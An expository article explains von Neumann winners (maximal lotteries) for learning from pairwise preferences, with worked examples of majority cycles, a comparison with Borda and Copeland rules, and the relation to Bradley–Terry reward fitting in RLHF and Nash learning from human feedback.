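# What a von Neumann winner policy guarantees and what it leaves unprotected

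## Pairwise preferences, majority cycles and the problem of choosing a best policy

A von Neumann winner is a policy, usually one that chooses partly at random, whose outputs win at least half the time when raters compare them with the outputs of any other policy. The idea comes from voting theory, and it matters to machine learning because many systems, especially large language models, learn from comparisons in which a rater, either a person or another model, says which of two outputs is better. These judgments are easy to make, but it is hard to choose the best policy from them because most raters can prefer A to B, most can prefer B to C, and most can still prefer C to A, even when every rater's own ranking is consistent.

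### Learning from a judge who only compares

Ordinary reinforcement learning assigns a numerical reward to what a system does, and the best policy is the one with the highest expected reward. This works for Go, where the rules determine who won. It works less well for a summary or a piece of advice, because nobody can write down the scoring rule, even though people can still tell a good answer from a bad one. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives this gap between recognizing a good answer and specifying one as the reason for learning from human judgments.

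*Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) describes a minimal setting that has an environment with states and actions but no rewards, and a comparison oracle that stands in for the human evaluator. A system acts for a fixed number of steps, producing a trajectory, which is the full sequence of states and actions. The oracle receives two trajectories and returns a single bit indicating which is better. For a language model, the simplest trajectory is one answer to one prompt, where the prompt is the text the model responds to, such as a question or the dialogue so far. A policy is a rule that gives each prompt a probability distribution over answers, so a language model that samples its text is a policy.

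Different raters may return different bits for the same pair, so the theory works with proportions. The preference probability P(a over b) is the chance that a randomly drawn rater prefers answer a to answer b, with a tie counting as one half. P(a over b) and P(b over a) therefore add up to 1. The margin carries the same information on a scale from −1 to 1:

M(a,b) = P(a over b) − P(b over a) = 2·P(a over b) − 1

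If 55% of raters prefer a, the margin is 0.10. Some papers use P in their theory and others use M, which changes only how the formulas look. An answer "beats" another when its preference probability is above one half.

The preference probability also extends to whole policies, where it is the chance that a random rater prefers the first policy's answer to the second's on a randomly drawn prompt. Because it averages over prompts, raters and the policies' own random choices, one policy can beat another overall while losing badly on some prompts or with some raters.

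### Turning comparisons back into scores

The standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), converts the comparisons back into a reward and then proceeds as usual. The conversion nearly always rests on the Bradley–Terry model, the assumption that every answer has a reward r and that preference probabilities depend on reward differences alone, through the logistic function:

P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

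Equal rewards give 50%, a lead of one unit gives about 73%, and a lead of two units gives about 88%. Engineers fit r to the recorded comparisons and then train the policy to score highly on it.

The Borda score, which needs no model of the raters, is an answer's chance of beating a comparison answer drawn from a given distribution. A Bradley–Terry reward with unlimited data and a separately fitted score for each answer ranks answers in Borda order, even when the model's assumption is false. The Borda score is an average over opponents, so an answer can have an excellent score and still lose to a particular rival. A Condorcet winner, by contrast, must beat every other answer in pairwise majority comparison.

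The two criteria can pick different answers, even in a simple population. Suppose 50% of raters rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, 5% rank them A, C, B, and 45% rank them B, C, A. Call this the 50/5/45 population. A is the first choice of 55%, so it beats both B and C by 55% to 45% and is the Condorcet winner. B beats C by 95% to 5%. If each answer is equally likely to be compared with either of the other two, the Borda scores are 55% for A, (45% + 95%)/2 = 70% for B, and 25% for C. B therefore has the highest Borda score even though it loses to A head to head.

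The Bradley–Terry model does not fit this population either, even though its majority preferences do not form a cycle. In the population, 55% prefer A to B and 95% prefer B to C. Under the model, about 96% would then prefer A to C, but only 55% do.

### How consistent raters produce a cycle

The 40/35/25 population differs from the previous one in its proportions and one of its rankings. In it, 40% of raters rank A over B over C, 35% rank B over C over A, and 25% rank C over A over B. The table gives the pairwise numbers for both populations.

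| Comparison | 50/5/45 population | 40/35/25 population |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 55% (margin 0.10) | 65% (margin 0.30) |
| B over C | 95% (margin 0.90) | 75% (margin 0.50) |
| A over C | 55% (margin 0.10) | 40% (margin −0.20) |

In the 40/35/25 population, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, the last by 60% to 40%. This is a majority cycle. It occurs even though each rater has an ordinary ranking from best to worst, because a different coalition forms each majority. The 40% and 25% groups put A above B, the 40% and 35% groups put B above C, and the 35% and 25% groups put C above A. Any two groups outvote the third, and each group loses exactly one of the three comparisons.

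This pattern is called the Condorcet paradox. In the textbook version there are three equal groups, so each majority is two thirds. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) studied how common such cycles are in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*. Three answers can be ranked in six ways, and when they randomly sampled the share of people holding each ranking, about 6% of the populations had a cycle. That percentage rises quickly with more answers. They also prove that if at least three raters draw their rankings independently from a certain family of random models, the probability of a cycle somewhere among the answers approaches one exponentially fast as the number of answers grows. Real raters share reasons for their opinions, so their rankings are surely more alike than the theorem assumes. The theorem is therefore better evidence that large answer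 sets can contain cycles than an estimate of how many a given dataset contains.

Cycles can arise even without people. In *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning with Skew-Symmetric Bilinear Utilities*, Gilbert, Zanuttini and colleagues use three loaded dice, where the higher roll wins. Die A shows 4 with probability 5/6 and otherwise 1. Die B shows 3 with probability 5/6 and otherwise 6. Die C shows 2 or 5 with equal probability. A beats B with probability 25/36, while B beats C and C beats A with probability 7/12 each.

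A single judge's preferences can also be cyclic. Psychologists have long disputed whether this happens in individual humans, but language models acting as judges do produce cycles. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Back to Blackwell*, found that asking such a judge about separate criteria, rather than for one overall verdict, reduced the intransitivity but did not eliminate it.

### Why "the best policy" can fail to exist

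With rewards, the best policy is the one with the highest expected reward. With comparisons, the natural substitute is the policy that beats all the others. In the 50/5/45 population, that is the policy that always answers A. In the 40/35/25 population, no such policy exists. Every deterministic policy there loses to another: always answering A loses to always answering C by 40% to 60%, always answering B loses to A by 35% to 65%, and always answering C loses to B by 25% to 75%.

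No reward model can agree with every majority in a cycle. As Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) point out for a similar example in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the reward would need r(A) > r(B), r(B) > r(C) and r(C) > r(A) all at once. Liu and colleagues prove that, leaving ties aside, a reward whose order agrees with every majority exists exactly when there is no cycle. Engineers can still fit a reward to data that contain a cycle, but the resulting ranking will contradict at least one majority.

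One can also pick a tie-breaking rule, but sensible rules disagree. In the 40/35/25 population, with the two opponents equally likely, the Borda scores are 52.5% for A, 55% for B and 42.5% for C, so Borda selects B, even though 65% of raters prefer A to B. Choosing the answer whose worst defeat is mildest selects A. The Copeland rule, which counts pairwise victories, gives each answer one win and so leaves a three-way tie. Someone still has to decide which majority to overrule, because the comparisons alone don't determine it.

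The problem is the lack of a Condorcet winner, which is slightly different from the presence of a cycle. With three answers and no ties, each implies the other. With four, a cycle can exist alongside a Condorcet winner. Liu and colleagues give an example in which three answers form a cycle but a fourth beats each of them, with 53%, 52% and 51% of preferences, so "best" is still well defined.

### Allowing the choice to be random

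The solution is to allow a mixed strategy, which draws its answer at random from fixed probabilities. Its support is the set of answers with positive probability. A simple example in the 40/35/25 population draws A, B and C with equal probability. Against a rival that always answers A, drawing A gives a tie (counted as half a win), drawing B wins with 35% of raters, and drawing C wins with 60%. The average win rate is 48.3%. The same calculation gives 46.7% against a rival that always answers B and 55% against one that always answers C.

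So the even draw still loses to two of its three rivals, but its worst result is 46.7%, whereas the best any fixed answer can do in its worst matchup is the 40% that A gets against C. Better weights close the remaining gap. That is the definition of the object: a von Neumann winner is a probability distribution over answers, or over policies, that is preferred to every rival with probability at least one half. In symbols, a policy π* is a von Neumann winner if

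P(π* over π) ≥ 1/2 for every rival policy π.

Von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 guarantees that at least one exists for any finite table of preference probabilities, cyclic or otherwise.

For the loaded dice, the winning mixture is 3/13 on A, 3/13 on B and 7/13 on C. Gilbert and colleagues use it to distinguish two ways of randomizing. A player could draw one die at the start using these probabilities, or decide in stages by throwing A with probability 3/13 and otherwise choosing between B and C with probabilities 3/10 and 7/10. Both methods give the same chance of each final roll, and so the same chance of winning. For language models, this means that a distribution over several policies can usually be replaced by one policy that randomizes as it goes, which avoids storing a whole collection of models.

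### One object under several names

Researchers have found this solution repeatedly, mostly without knowing of one another, and its many names make the literature confusing. Brandt (2022), in *Stochastic Choice and Dynamics based on Pairwise Comparisons*, traces it to Germain Kreweras, who proposed in a 1965 paper to get around the Condorcet paradox with a randomized Condorcet winner. Fishburn (1984), in *Probabilistic Social Choice Based on Simple Voting Comparisons*, developed the idea into a voting procedure that uses the ballots to construct a lottery over the candidates that is "socially as preferred as every other lottery", then draws the winner from it. He called this a maximal lottery, a term social choice theorists still use. Later authors on voting called the solution the game theory procedure or the game theory method.

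Voting theory offers another argument for maximal lotteries besides the even-chance property. In *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015) showed that maximal lotteries are the only rule that satisfies two requirements no deterministic rule can meet together. The first is that if two separate groups of voters would each get the same outcome, merging the groups should not change it. The second is that groups of similar candidates should be treated consistently, so that adding near-copies of one candidate does not affect the others.

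The name "von Neumann winner" comes from a machine learning paper, *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues, 2015), which studied systems such as search engines that can show a user a blend of two rankings of results and observe which one the user favors. In a dueling bandit problem, the learner repeatedly picks two actions, sees which wins, and tries to find the best one. In the contextual version, it first observes information about the situation, such as the query. Earlier algorithms had mostly assumed that a Condorcet winner exists. Dudík and colleagues considered that assumption unrealistic for large sets of policies, and they rejected the Borda and Copeland winners because duplicating an action can change which action wins. They instead treated each policy as a single action, built a table of the expected results of duels between every pair of policies, and took a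 von Neumann winner of that table.

Swamy and colleagues brought the concept to reinforcement learning from human feedback as the "minimax winner", noting that it is also known as the von Neumann winner. This name can cause confusion because voting theorists also use "minimax" for the deterministic rule that elects the candidate whose worst defeat is narrowest. In the 40/35/25 population, that rule elects A, but A alone is not a von Neumann winner.

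Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, arrived at the same target from game theory. In their game, two players each choose a policy, and the first player's payoff is the probability that the first policy is preferred to the second. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices from which neither player gains by deviating, and in this symmetric game the equilibrium policies are exactly the von Neumann winners. Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) trains a language model toward that equilibrium. Halpern and colleagues confirm that, for one prompt with a finite set of answers, the NLHF solution and the maximal lottery coincide. This holds for the game as described above, but in practice NLHF adds a KL penalty for diverging from the starting model, and the penalized game generally has a different equilibrium policy.

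## The guarantee: at least an even chance against every rival

Take one prompt with a finite number of possible answers, and let p(a) be the probability that a policy gives answer a. In terms of margins, the policy is a von Neumann winner if, for every answer b,

Σ p(a)·M(a,b) ≥ 0, summing over all answers a.

The sum is the policy's average margin over a rival that always answers b. If it is at least zero, the policy is preferred to that rival with probability at least one half. Only rivals that always give the same answer need to be checked, because the margin over a rival that randomizes is an average of the margins over those rivals, so it is also at least zero. A set of n answers therefore gives n inequalities to check. When a Condorcet winner exists, a policy that always gives that answer satisfies all of them.

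### Why a winner always exists

Let M(p,q) be the expected margin of policy p over policy q when each draws its answer independently. In a two-player game, one player chooses p to maximize M(p,q) and the other chooses q to minimize it. If each player must choose a single fixed answer, it matters who commits first. In the 40/35/25 population, the best first choice is A, which loses to C by 0.20, so a player who chooses second can always win by at least 0.20. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, when both players may randomize, the best expected margin that the player choosing p can guarantee is the same whether they commit first or second. This margin is the value of the game, v.

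The minimax theorem applies to any finite game of this kind, and by itself it leaves v unknown. The missing fact is that margins are antisymmetric: exchanging two answers flips the sign, so M(a,b) = −M(b,a), and therefore M(p,q) = −M(q,p) for whole policies. Brandt combines the two facts in a short proof:

1. v = max over p of min over q of M(p,q), by definition.
2. v = min over q of max over p of M(p,q), by the minimax theorem.
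3. v = min over q of max over p of −M(q,p), by antisymmetry.
4. v = −(max over q of min over p of M(q,p)), because pulling out a minus sign turns each minimum into a maximum and each maximum into a minimum.
5. v = −v, because the bracket in step 4 is step 1 with the letters exchanged.

Because v equals its own negative, v = 0. Some policy p therefore has a worst-case margin of zero and satisfies every inequality in the definition. These inequalities are linear in p, so a linear program can find p when the table of margins is small enough to write down.

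The proof needs antisymmetry. A real population of raters always has it once ties count as one half, but a learned model of the raters may not. Munos and colleagues assume it for their preference model, and Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, note that several preference models in practical use do not ensure that P(a over b) and P(b over a) add up to 1. Suppose a model puts the chance of A over B at 40% and the chance of B over A also at 40%, perhaps because it favors whichever answer it reads second. The best policy then draws A and B equally often and secures only 45%. Averaging P(a over b) with 1 − P(b over a) restores antisymmetry.

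A von Neumann winner may not exist if the set of possible answers is infinite. Suppose raters always prefer the longer of two answers and there is no limit on length. Then for any distribution over lengths, some length beats almost every draw. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) limits answers to a maximum length, which makes the set enormous but finite. Swamy and colleagues instead use Sion's more general minimax theorem, which covers infinite sets of policies under conditions that rule out cases like this one.

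### Why one half is the ceiling

No policy can guarantee better than an even chance against every rival, because a rival can use the same policy. Antisymmetry gives M(p,p) = −M(p,p), so M(p,p) = 0, and any policy has exactly an even chance against an independent copy of itself. This is true even of a Condorcet winner, which beats every other answer but ties itself. *Distortion of Metric Voting with Bounded Randomness* (2026) states the same result as a theorem about elections, where the value of the game is 1/2 when the payoff is a share of voters.

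The same equation shows that the winner's average margin is zero against a rival that always gives one of the winner's own answers. The winner gives each answer b with probability p(b) and has an average margin m(b) over a rival that always answers b. Its margin over itself is the sum of p(b)·m(b) over all answers b, and that sum is zero. No term can be negative, because p(b) is a probability and m(b) is at least zero by the definition of a winner. So every term is zero, and m(b) = 0 whenever p(b) > 0.

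Every answer in the support therefore ties the winner exactly, and the winner can strictly beat only answers it never gives. A perfect von Neumann winner tested against an answer in its own support has an expected win rate of 50%, so that result is not evidence that training failed.

### Solving a three-answer cycle

These ties make a three-answer cycle easy to solve. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. All three answers must be in the support. A single answer won't do, since each one loses to another. Two answers won't do either: a policy that mixes only A and B, for instance, ties a rival that always answers A whenever it draws A and loses on average whenever it draws B. With all three in the support, each rival must tie the winner, which gives three equations:

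- Against A: p(C)·M(C,A) = p(B)·M(A,B)
- Against B: p(A)·M(A,B) = p(C)·M(B,C)
- Against C: p(B)·M(B,C) = p(A)·M(C,A)

Their solution is

p(A) : p(B) : p(C) = M(B,C) : M(C,A) : M(A,B).

Each answer's weight is proportional to the margin between the other two. In the 40/35/25 population, those margins are 0.50, 0.20 and 0.30. They happen to add up to 1, so the winner answers A 50% of the time, B 20% and C 30%. The table shows the check against the three fixed rivals.

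| Rival always answers | Winner draws A (0.5) | Winner draws B (0.2) | Winner draws C (0.3) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 × 50% = 25% | 0.2 × 35% = 7% | 0.3 × 60% = 18% | 50% |
| B | 0.5 × 65% = 32.5% | 0.2 × 50% = 10% | 0.3 × 25% = 7.5% | 50% |
| C | 0.5 × 40% = 20% | 0.2 × 75% = 15% | 0.3 × 50% = 15% | 50% |

These weights are set so that no rival has an advantage, and they don't measure quality or popularity. B has the highest Borda score of the three but gets the smallest weight, while C has the lowest Borda score but gets more weight than B. In the loaded dice example, die C gets the largest weight because die A beats die B by a margin of 7/18, while the other two margins are only 3/18 each. If someone reloaded die A to beat B even more often without changing the other two margins, A's weight would go down and C's would go up.

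Munos and colleagues give an example in which the weights are easier to interpret. The population has three types. Each type has a definite preference about one pair of answers and is indifferent about the other two, so the margin on each pair equals the share of people who care about it. One type makes up 1/3 − ε of the population and the other two make up 1/3 + ε/2 each, for small ε. The winner's probabilities are these three shares, so they change smoothly with the population. A Bradley–Terry reward fitted to these people ranks one answer highest when ε is slightly positive and a different one when ε is slightly negative, so a policy that maximizes the reward jumps between the two.

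### When there is only one winner

A population can have more than one von Neumann winner. If raters split evenly between two answers, every mixture of the two is a winner. Any mixture of two winners is also a winner, so a population has either one or infinitely many.

A population has several von Neumann winners only by exact coincidence. Brandl and colleagues show that whenever this happens, an arbitrarily similar population has only one. According to *A Natural Adaptive Process for Collective Decision-Making* (2021), the winner is unique if the number of voters is odd and no voter is indifferent between any two alternatives. The vote margin in each head-to-head contest is then an odd number, and earlier work on zero-sum games had proved that a symmetric game with odd payoffs has a single solution.

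*The Distribution of Optimal Strategies in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Brandl, 2016) proves that a unique winner also has an odd number of answers in its support. Two answers, for example, can't form a unique winner's support, because either one beats the other or they tie and any mixture of them does equally well. Brandl also considers random margins, in a broad class of models where either direction of each comparison is equally likely, and shows that with n answers, every odd-sized set of them has the same 1 in 2ⁿ⁻¹ chance of being the support. With ten answers, a single answer wins outright only 10/512 of the time, or about 2%, and the average support contains half the answers.

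Real comparisons look much less random. Dudík and colleagues sampled more than a million preference tables from a dataset of search-engine rankers, using simulated users to generate the comparisons. No winner put weight on more than five rankers, and the vast majority used one or three. Presumably some rankers are simply better than others, which the random model leaves out. But the dataset had only 136 rankers, and a language model can produce vastly more distinct answers, so a winner over those answers may put weight on more than five.

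### What the guarantee averages over

There is a single policy p such that, for every rival policy q, if p and q each draw an answer and a random rater compares the two, the rater prefers p's answer with probability at least one half.

The order of "there is" and "for every" matters because the von Neumann winner is fixed before the rival is chosen and uses the same probabilities against every rival. If the policy could be chosen after the rival, the guarantee would be trivial, since copying the rival always gives an even chance. The rival can be chosen with knowledge of the winner's probabilities, but not of the answer drawn from them, because a rival that depends on the draw can often do better.

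The guarantee holds for every rival, but only on average over the winner's draw, the rival's draw and raters, and also over prompts when there are many. An average of one half can hide large differences between groups. Suppose a rival always answers A in the 40/35/25 population. The 40% who rank A first never prefer the winner's answer, but they are indifferent when it is also A. This happens half the time and counts as half a win, so the winner's win rate with this group is 0.25. With the 35% who rank A last, it is 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.75. The remaining 25% prefer only C to A, which gives 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55. Weighted by group size, the average is 0.10 + 0.2625 + 0.1375 = 0.5. The table adds the other two rivals.

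| Rival always answers | 40% who rank A, B, C | 35% who rank B, C, A | 25% who rank C, A, B | All raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25% | 75% | 55% | 50% |
| B | 60% | 10% | 90% | 50% |
| C | 85% | 35% | 15% | 50% |

The guarantee constrains only the last column, so fewer than half the users can prefer the policy to a given rival. Against a rival that always answers C, only the first group usually favors the winner, while the other 60% of raters usually prefer the rival. The overall figure still reaches 50% because the first group favors the winner so heavily.

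Papers sometimes describe the guarantee less precisely than the theorem does. Munos and colleagues write of a policy that "consistently" generates responses preferred to those of any competitor, but the theorem guarantees only at least an even chance on average. Maura-Rivero and colleagues describe maximal lotteries as aiming to maximize the probability of selecting an alternative that would win a majority comparison against any other. In a majority cycle no such alternative exists, so that probability is zero for every lottery. *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion* (2026) comes closer, stating that the drawn candidate beats each candidate for a majority of voters "in expectation".

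To guarantee an even chance with a random rater, the average must also use the size of each majority. Some voting theorists, Kreweras among them, used only its direction. The 40/35/25 population then becomes rock, paper, scissors, and the solution is the even draw. That draw wins as many majority contests as it loses but, as shown earlier, gets less than half the raters against two of the three fixed rivals.

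### Answers that get no weight

If a Condorcet winner exists, the only von Neumann winner is the policy that always gives it. Against that policy, one that sometimes gives a different answer loses on those draws and ties on the rest, so its average margin is negative. In the 50/5/45 population, the von Neumann winner therefore always answers A.

A von Neumann winner gives zero probability to an answer that loses to every other answer. Any answer it gives with positive probability must tie with it exactly. The losing answer could tie only if the winner gave that answer every time, and a policy that did so would lose to every other answer, so it would not be a von Neumann winner.

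By the same reasoning, a winner's support always stays within what voting theorists call the Smith set, the smallest set of answers whose members all beat everything outside it. Suppose a policy sometimes answers from outside this set. If it also sometimes answers from inside, it loses to a rival that is the same policy restricted to the inside answers, because it ties this rival when it draws from inside and loses on average when it draws from outside. If it never answers from inside, any inside answer beats it, so in both cases the policy is not a winner.

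The support can be smaller than the Smith set. In an example from Liu and colleagues, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one. A fourth answer, D, beats A by two to one but loses to B and C by the same ratio. All four belong to the Smith set, because A, B and C form a cycle and D beats A. Yet the unique von Neumann winner picks A, B and C with equal probability and never picks D, which it beats with probability 5/9.

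Brandl and colleagues note another exclusion, which goes back to Fishburn. If every rater prefers a to b, then b gets zero probability. When raters have consistent rankings, anyone who prefers b to some third answer also prefers a to that answer. So a does at least as well as b against every answer, and strictly better against a and b themselves. If b had positive probability, it would tie the winner, and a would then beat the winner, which the guarantee rules out.

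These exclusions hold despite considerable error in the measured preferences. Shi and colleagues studied games that use a transformation of the preference probabilities instead of the probabilities themselves. They proved that, for transformations continuous at one half, the solution always stays inside the Smith set exactly when the transformed game is still symmetric and every losing preference still counts as a loss. A policy trained on a preference model that exaggerates all majorities in the same symmetric way would therefore still avoid answers outside the set. However, its weights within the set would generally change, and it would then lose the guarantee of at least an even chance against every rival when real raters judge.

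### Why the answer with the most victories can lose

The Copeland rule, a seemingly simpler way to handle cycles, picks the answer with the most pairwise victories. Dudík and colleagues constructed a table of five answers in which the von Neumann winner never gives the answer that the Copeland rule picks. Each entry below is the chance that a rater prefers the row's answer to the column's.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Victories | Weight in the winner |
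|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | – | 75% | 25% | 75% | 2.5% | 2 | 1/3 |
| Answer 2 | 25% | – | 75% | 40% | 75% | 2 | 1/3 |
| Answer 3 | 75% | 25% | – | 40% | 75% | 2 | 1/3 |
| Answer 4 | 25% | 60% | 60% | – | 75% | 3 | 0 |
| Answer 5 | 97.5% | 25% | 25% | 25% | – | 1 | 0 |
| Von Neumann winner | 50% | 50% | 50% | 51.7% | 50.8% | | |

Answer 4 has the most victories and the highest Borda score when each opponent is equally likely. But two of its victories are only 60% to 40%, and a policy that always gives answer 4 loses 75% of the time to a rival that always gives answer 1. The von Neumann winner chooses answers 1, 2 and 3 with equal probability. It ties each of them and narrowly beats answers 4 and 5.

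Copeland's rule leaves a three-way tie in the 40/35/25 population, but a duplicate answer can break it. If we add an answer, A′, that says the same thing as A in words that raters find equally good, C beats both versions of A. C then has two victories while every other answer has one, so Copeland's rule selects C, the first choice of only 25% of raters. The von Neumann winner can divide A's probability of 0.5 between A and A′ in any way, and B and C keep their 0.2 and 0.3. Sensitivity to duplicates matters for language models, which can phrase nearly any answer in many equivalent ways.

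Clashes as sharp as the one in the five-answer table seem rare in practice. In the search-ranker data, the von Neumann winner's support included at least one Copeland winner in more than 99.9% of the sampled tables, and in most of them it included every Copeland winner.

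## Why the winner reduces to the highest-reward answer when preferences are transitive

If raters' preferences come from an underlying reward, the von Neumann winner is the policy that always gives the highest-reward answer. It has no need to randomize, and it is the same policy that ordinary reward maximization would produce. Wang and colleagues state that the von Neumann winner is the optimal policy if preferences follow a utility and the environment is deterministic. Real raters and training runs often violate these conditions. The utility is also the raters' own, which may differ from the reward that engineers fit to their comparisons.

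### The argument from three premises

For a single prompt, the argument needs three premises:

1. There is a reward r such that P(a over b) = F(r(a) − r(b)), where F is strictly increasing and F(0) = 1/2.
2. Every answer is available, so a policy can put all its probability on any one of them.
3. One answer has a higher reward than all the others.

The top answer's reward is higher than any other answer's, so by the first premise it beats each of them with probability above one half, which makes it the Condorcet winner. By the second premise, a policy may give this answer every time. When a Condorcet winner exists, the policy that always gives it is the only von Neumann winner. That policy also maximizes expected reward, because an average of rewards can't exceed the largest one.

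The Bradley–Terry model is the case in which F is the logistic function, but the argument works for any increasing F. Suppose half the raters follow Bradley–Terry with rewards of 6, 3 and 0 for answers A, B and C, while the other half can't tell the answers apart and choose at random. Then 72.6% prefer A to B and 72.6% prefer B to C. Bradley–Terry would predict from those two figures that 87.6% prefer A to C, but only 74.9% do. The model doesn't fit this population, but the first premise holds with an F that ranges from 25% to 75%, and the von Neumann winner still always answers A.

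### A Condorcet winner is enough

The argument uses the reward only to establish that one answer beats all the others, so preferences among the other answers don't matter. In the four-answer example described earlier, three answers form a cycle and the fourth beats each of them by a few points. No reward can represent those preferences, but the von Neumann winner still always gives the fourth answer. Liu and colleagues prove more generally that, if no two answers tie, a von Neumann winner that always gives the same answer exists exactly when there is a Condorcet winner. Transitivity guarantees a Condorcet winner, since a finite set of answers in a strict majority order has a top answer, but there can be one without transitivity.

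If a reward exists and several answers share its highest value, each of them ties the others and beats every other answer. Any mixture of these top answers is therefore a von Neumann winner, and no other policy is, because a policy that sometimes gives a lower-reward answer loses to one that always gives a top answer. These mixtures are also the only policies that maximize expected reward.

When preferences don't come from a reward, ties can allow a von Neumann winner to include an answer that loses to another. Suppose A ties B, A beats C by 60% to 40%, and C beats B by 60% to 40%. Always answering A is a von Neumann winner. Drawing A and B with equal probability is also one, because it ties against always answering A, B, or C, even though B on its own loses to C.

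### When each rater has a reward but the population does not

The first premise is about the population, and it can fail even when the same assumption holds for every rater. If each rater in the 40/35/25 population instead follows a Bradley–Terry model, with rewards of 10, 5 and 0 for their first, second and third choices, they occasionally choose against their own ranking. Averaged over the population, raters still choose A over B 64.6% of the time, B over C 74.5% of the time, and C over A 59.6% of the time, so the majority preferences form a cycle even though every rater has a reward function.

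Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, treat this as a case of "hidden context", meaning anything that affects a comparison but the reward model does not receive as input. Examples include the rater's identity, the criterion the rater was told to apply, and the rater's momentary lapses.

They also identify a case in which hidden context is harmless. Each answer has an average utility over all contexts, and the differences between contexts are treated as noise around that average. If the noise is independent and identically distributed across answers, then, under a mild technical condition, a fitted Bradley–Terry reward ranks the answers by average utility. In any pair, the answer with the higher average utility also wins most comparisons, so the von Neumann winner gives the top-ranked answer. These assumptions describe careless raters who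 basically agree fairly well, but they describe raters with different values poorly, because someone who dislikes one answer for a reason will usually dislike similar answers too, so the noise is not independent.

### The reward that training fits

Even when the majorities are transitive, training does not necessarily produce the reward used in the collapse argument. Under ideal conditions, it produces a reward that ranks answers by their Borda scores. The proof is short, and Halpern and colleagues trace its central identity to Ernst Zermelo. Bradley and Terry later rediscovered it.

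Fitting adjusts the rewards until the recorded comparisons are as likely as possible. At the best fit, a small change to one answer's reward can't improve matters. The effect of such a change is proportional to the gap between the answer's actual average win rate and the average win rate that the model predicts for it, so that gap must be zero:

average over b of P(a over b) = average over b of 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

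The left side is the Borda score of a. If the average includes each answer's tie with itself, the right side is the same increasing function of r(a) for every answer. A higher fitted reward therefore goes with a higher Borda score, whether or not the model is true. (This assumes that raters compare all pairs equally often. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) notes that the two rankings may differ otherwise.)

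If the first premise holds, an answer with a higher reward does better against every opponent and therefore on average, so the Borda ranking and the fitted reward both put the right answer on top, even if the true F is not logistic. The 50/5/45 population shows what can happen when the premise fails. Its majorities are transitive, but A beats both B and C with 55% of raters. B and C would therefore need equal rewards under any strictly increasing F, but 95% of raters prefer B to C.

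If each pair is compared equally often, the fitted rewards are about 1.33 for B, 0.89 for A and 0 for C.

| Comparison | Share of raters | Share predicted by the fitted reward |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 55% | 39% |
| A over C | 55% | 71% |
| B over C | 95% | 79% |

Every prediction is wrong by 16 points, but the errors cancel in the averages. A's average win rate is 55% in both columns, and B's is 70%. A policy that maximizes this reward always answers B, even though 55% of raters prefer A. The von Neumann winner answers A.

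So the von Neumann winner here is the answer that maximizes a reward agreeing with the majority order, such as 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that fitting a reward can go wrong in another way that a majority vote would not. Even if most of the feedback on every pair favors the answer with the higher average utility, the fitted reward can rank some pair in the wrong order.

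How engineers prepare the data can change this result. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent systems replace the raters' split votes on each pair with the majority's choice before fitting. The fitted reward then ranks answers by their number of pairwise victories, which is the Copeland rule. A Condorcet winner has the most victories, so A comes first in the 50/5/45 population. Engineers can instead change the fitting procedure. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), Hollender and Kraiczy have shown that suitably reweighting the Bradley–Terry loss makes the reward respect pairwise majorities.

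The same paper cites a result by Xiao and colleagues that standard RLHF respects majorities and selects a Condorcet winner if a single evaluator labels each pair. This is not a way around the Borda theorem, because the "majority" on each pair is then whatever that one evaluator chose. Suppose a different random member of the 50/5/45 population labels each of the three pairs. A wins both of its comparisons with probability 0.55 × 0.55, or about 30%, while B wins both of its own with probability 0.45 × 0.95, or about 43%. The fitted reward agrees with the labels, but it is more likely to put B alone at the top than A.

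### When the best answer is out of reach

The second premise, that every answer is available, is easy to overlook. Suppose a company must deploy one of two finished models. The first always gives an answer with a reward of 1. The second gives an answer with a reward of 10 on 30% of draws and one with a reward of 0 on the rest. Raters follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly.

The second model has the higher expected reward, 3 against 1. Its excellent answer beats the first model's answer 99.99% of the time, and its poor answer wins 26.9% of the time. Its overall win rate is 0.3 × 0.9999 + 0.7 × 0.269, or about 48.8%, so it loses the comparison and the first model is the von Neumann winner of the two. If the company could build a model that always gave the answer worth 10, that model would have both the highest expected reward and the best win rate.

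The conflict arises because a win counts once, however large the difference in reward. A lead of 3 units wins 95% of comparisons, so increasing it to 9 adds less than 5 percentage points. The logistic function is close to a straight line for small differences, so the two criteria tend to agree there. If all the rewards in the example were a tenth as large, the second model would win 54.6% of comparisons and come out ahead on both criteria.

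Munos and colleagues give an example in which only some mixtures of answers are allowed. Three answers have rewards of 0, log 2 (about 0.69) and log 9 (about 2.20), and preferences again follow Bradley–Terry. If every policy is allowed, always giving the answer worth log 9 is best by either standard. But if policies must give the worst answer exactly twice as often as the best one, the highest expected reward is 0.73, from giving the worst answer two thirds of the time and the best answer one third of the time. Always giving the middle answer earns only 0.69. Yet the middle answer beats the worst with probability 2/3 and the best with probability 2/11, so it beats the mixture with probability 50/99, about half a percentage point above even. This proves that the criteria can differ, but it isn't evidence that the difference is usually large.

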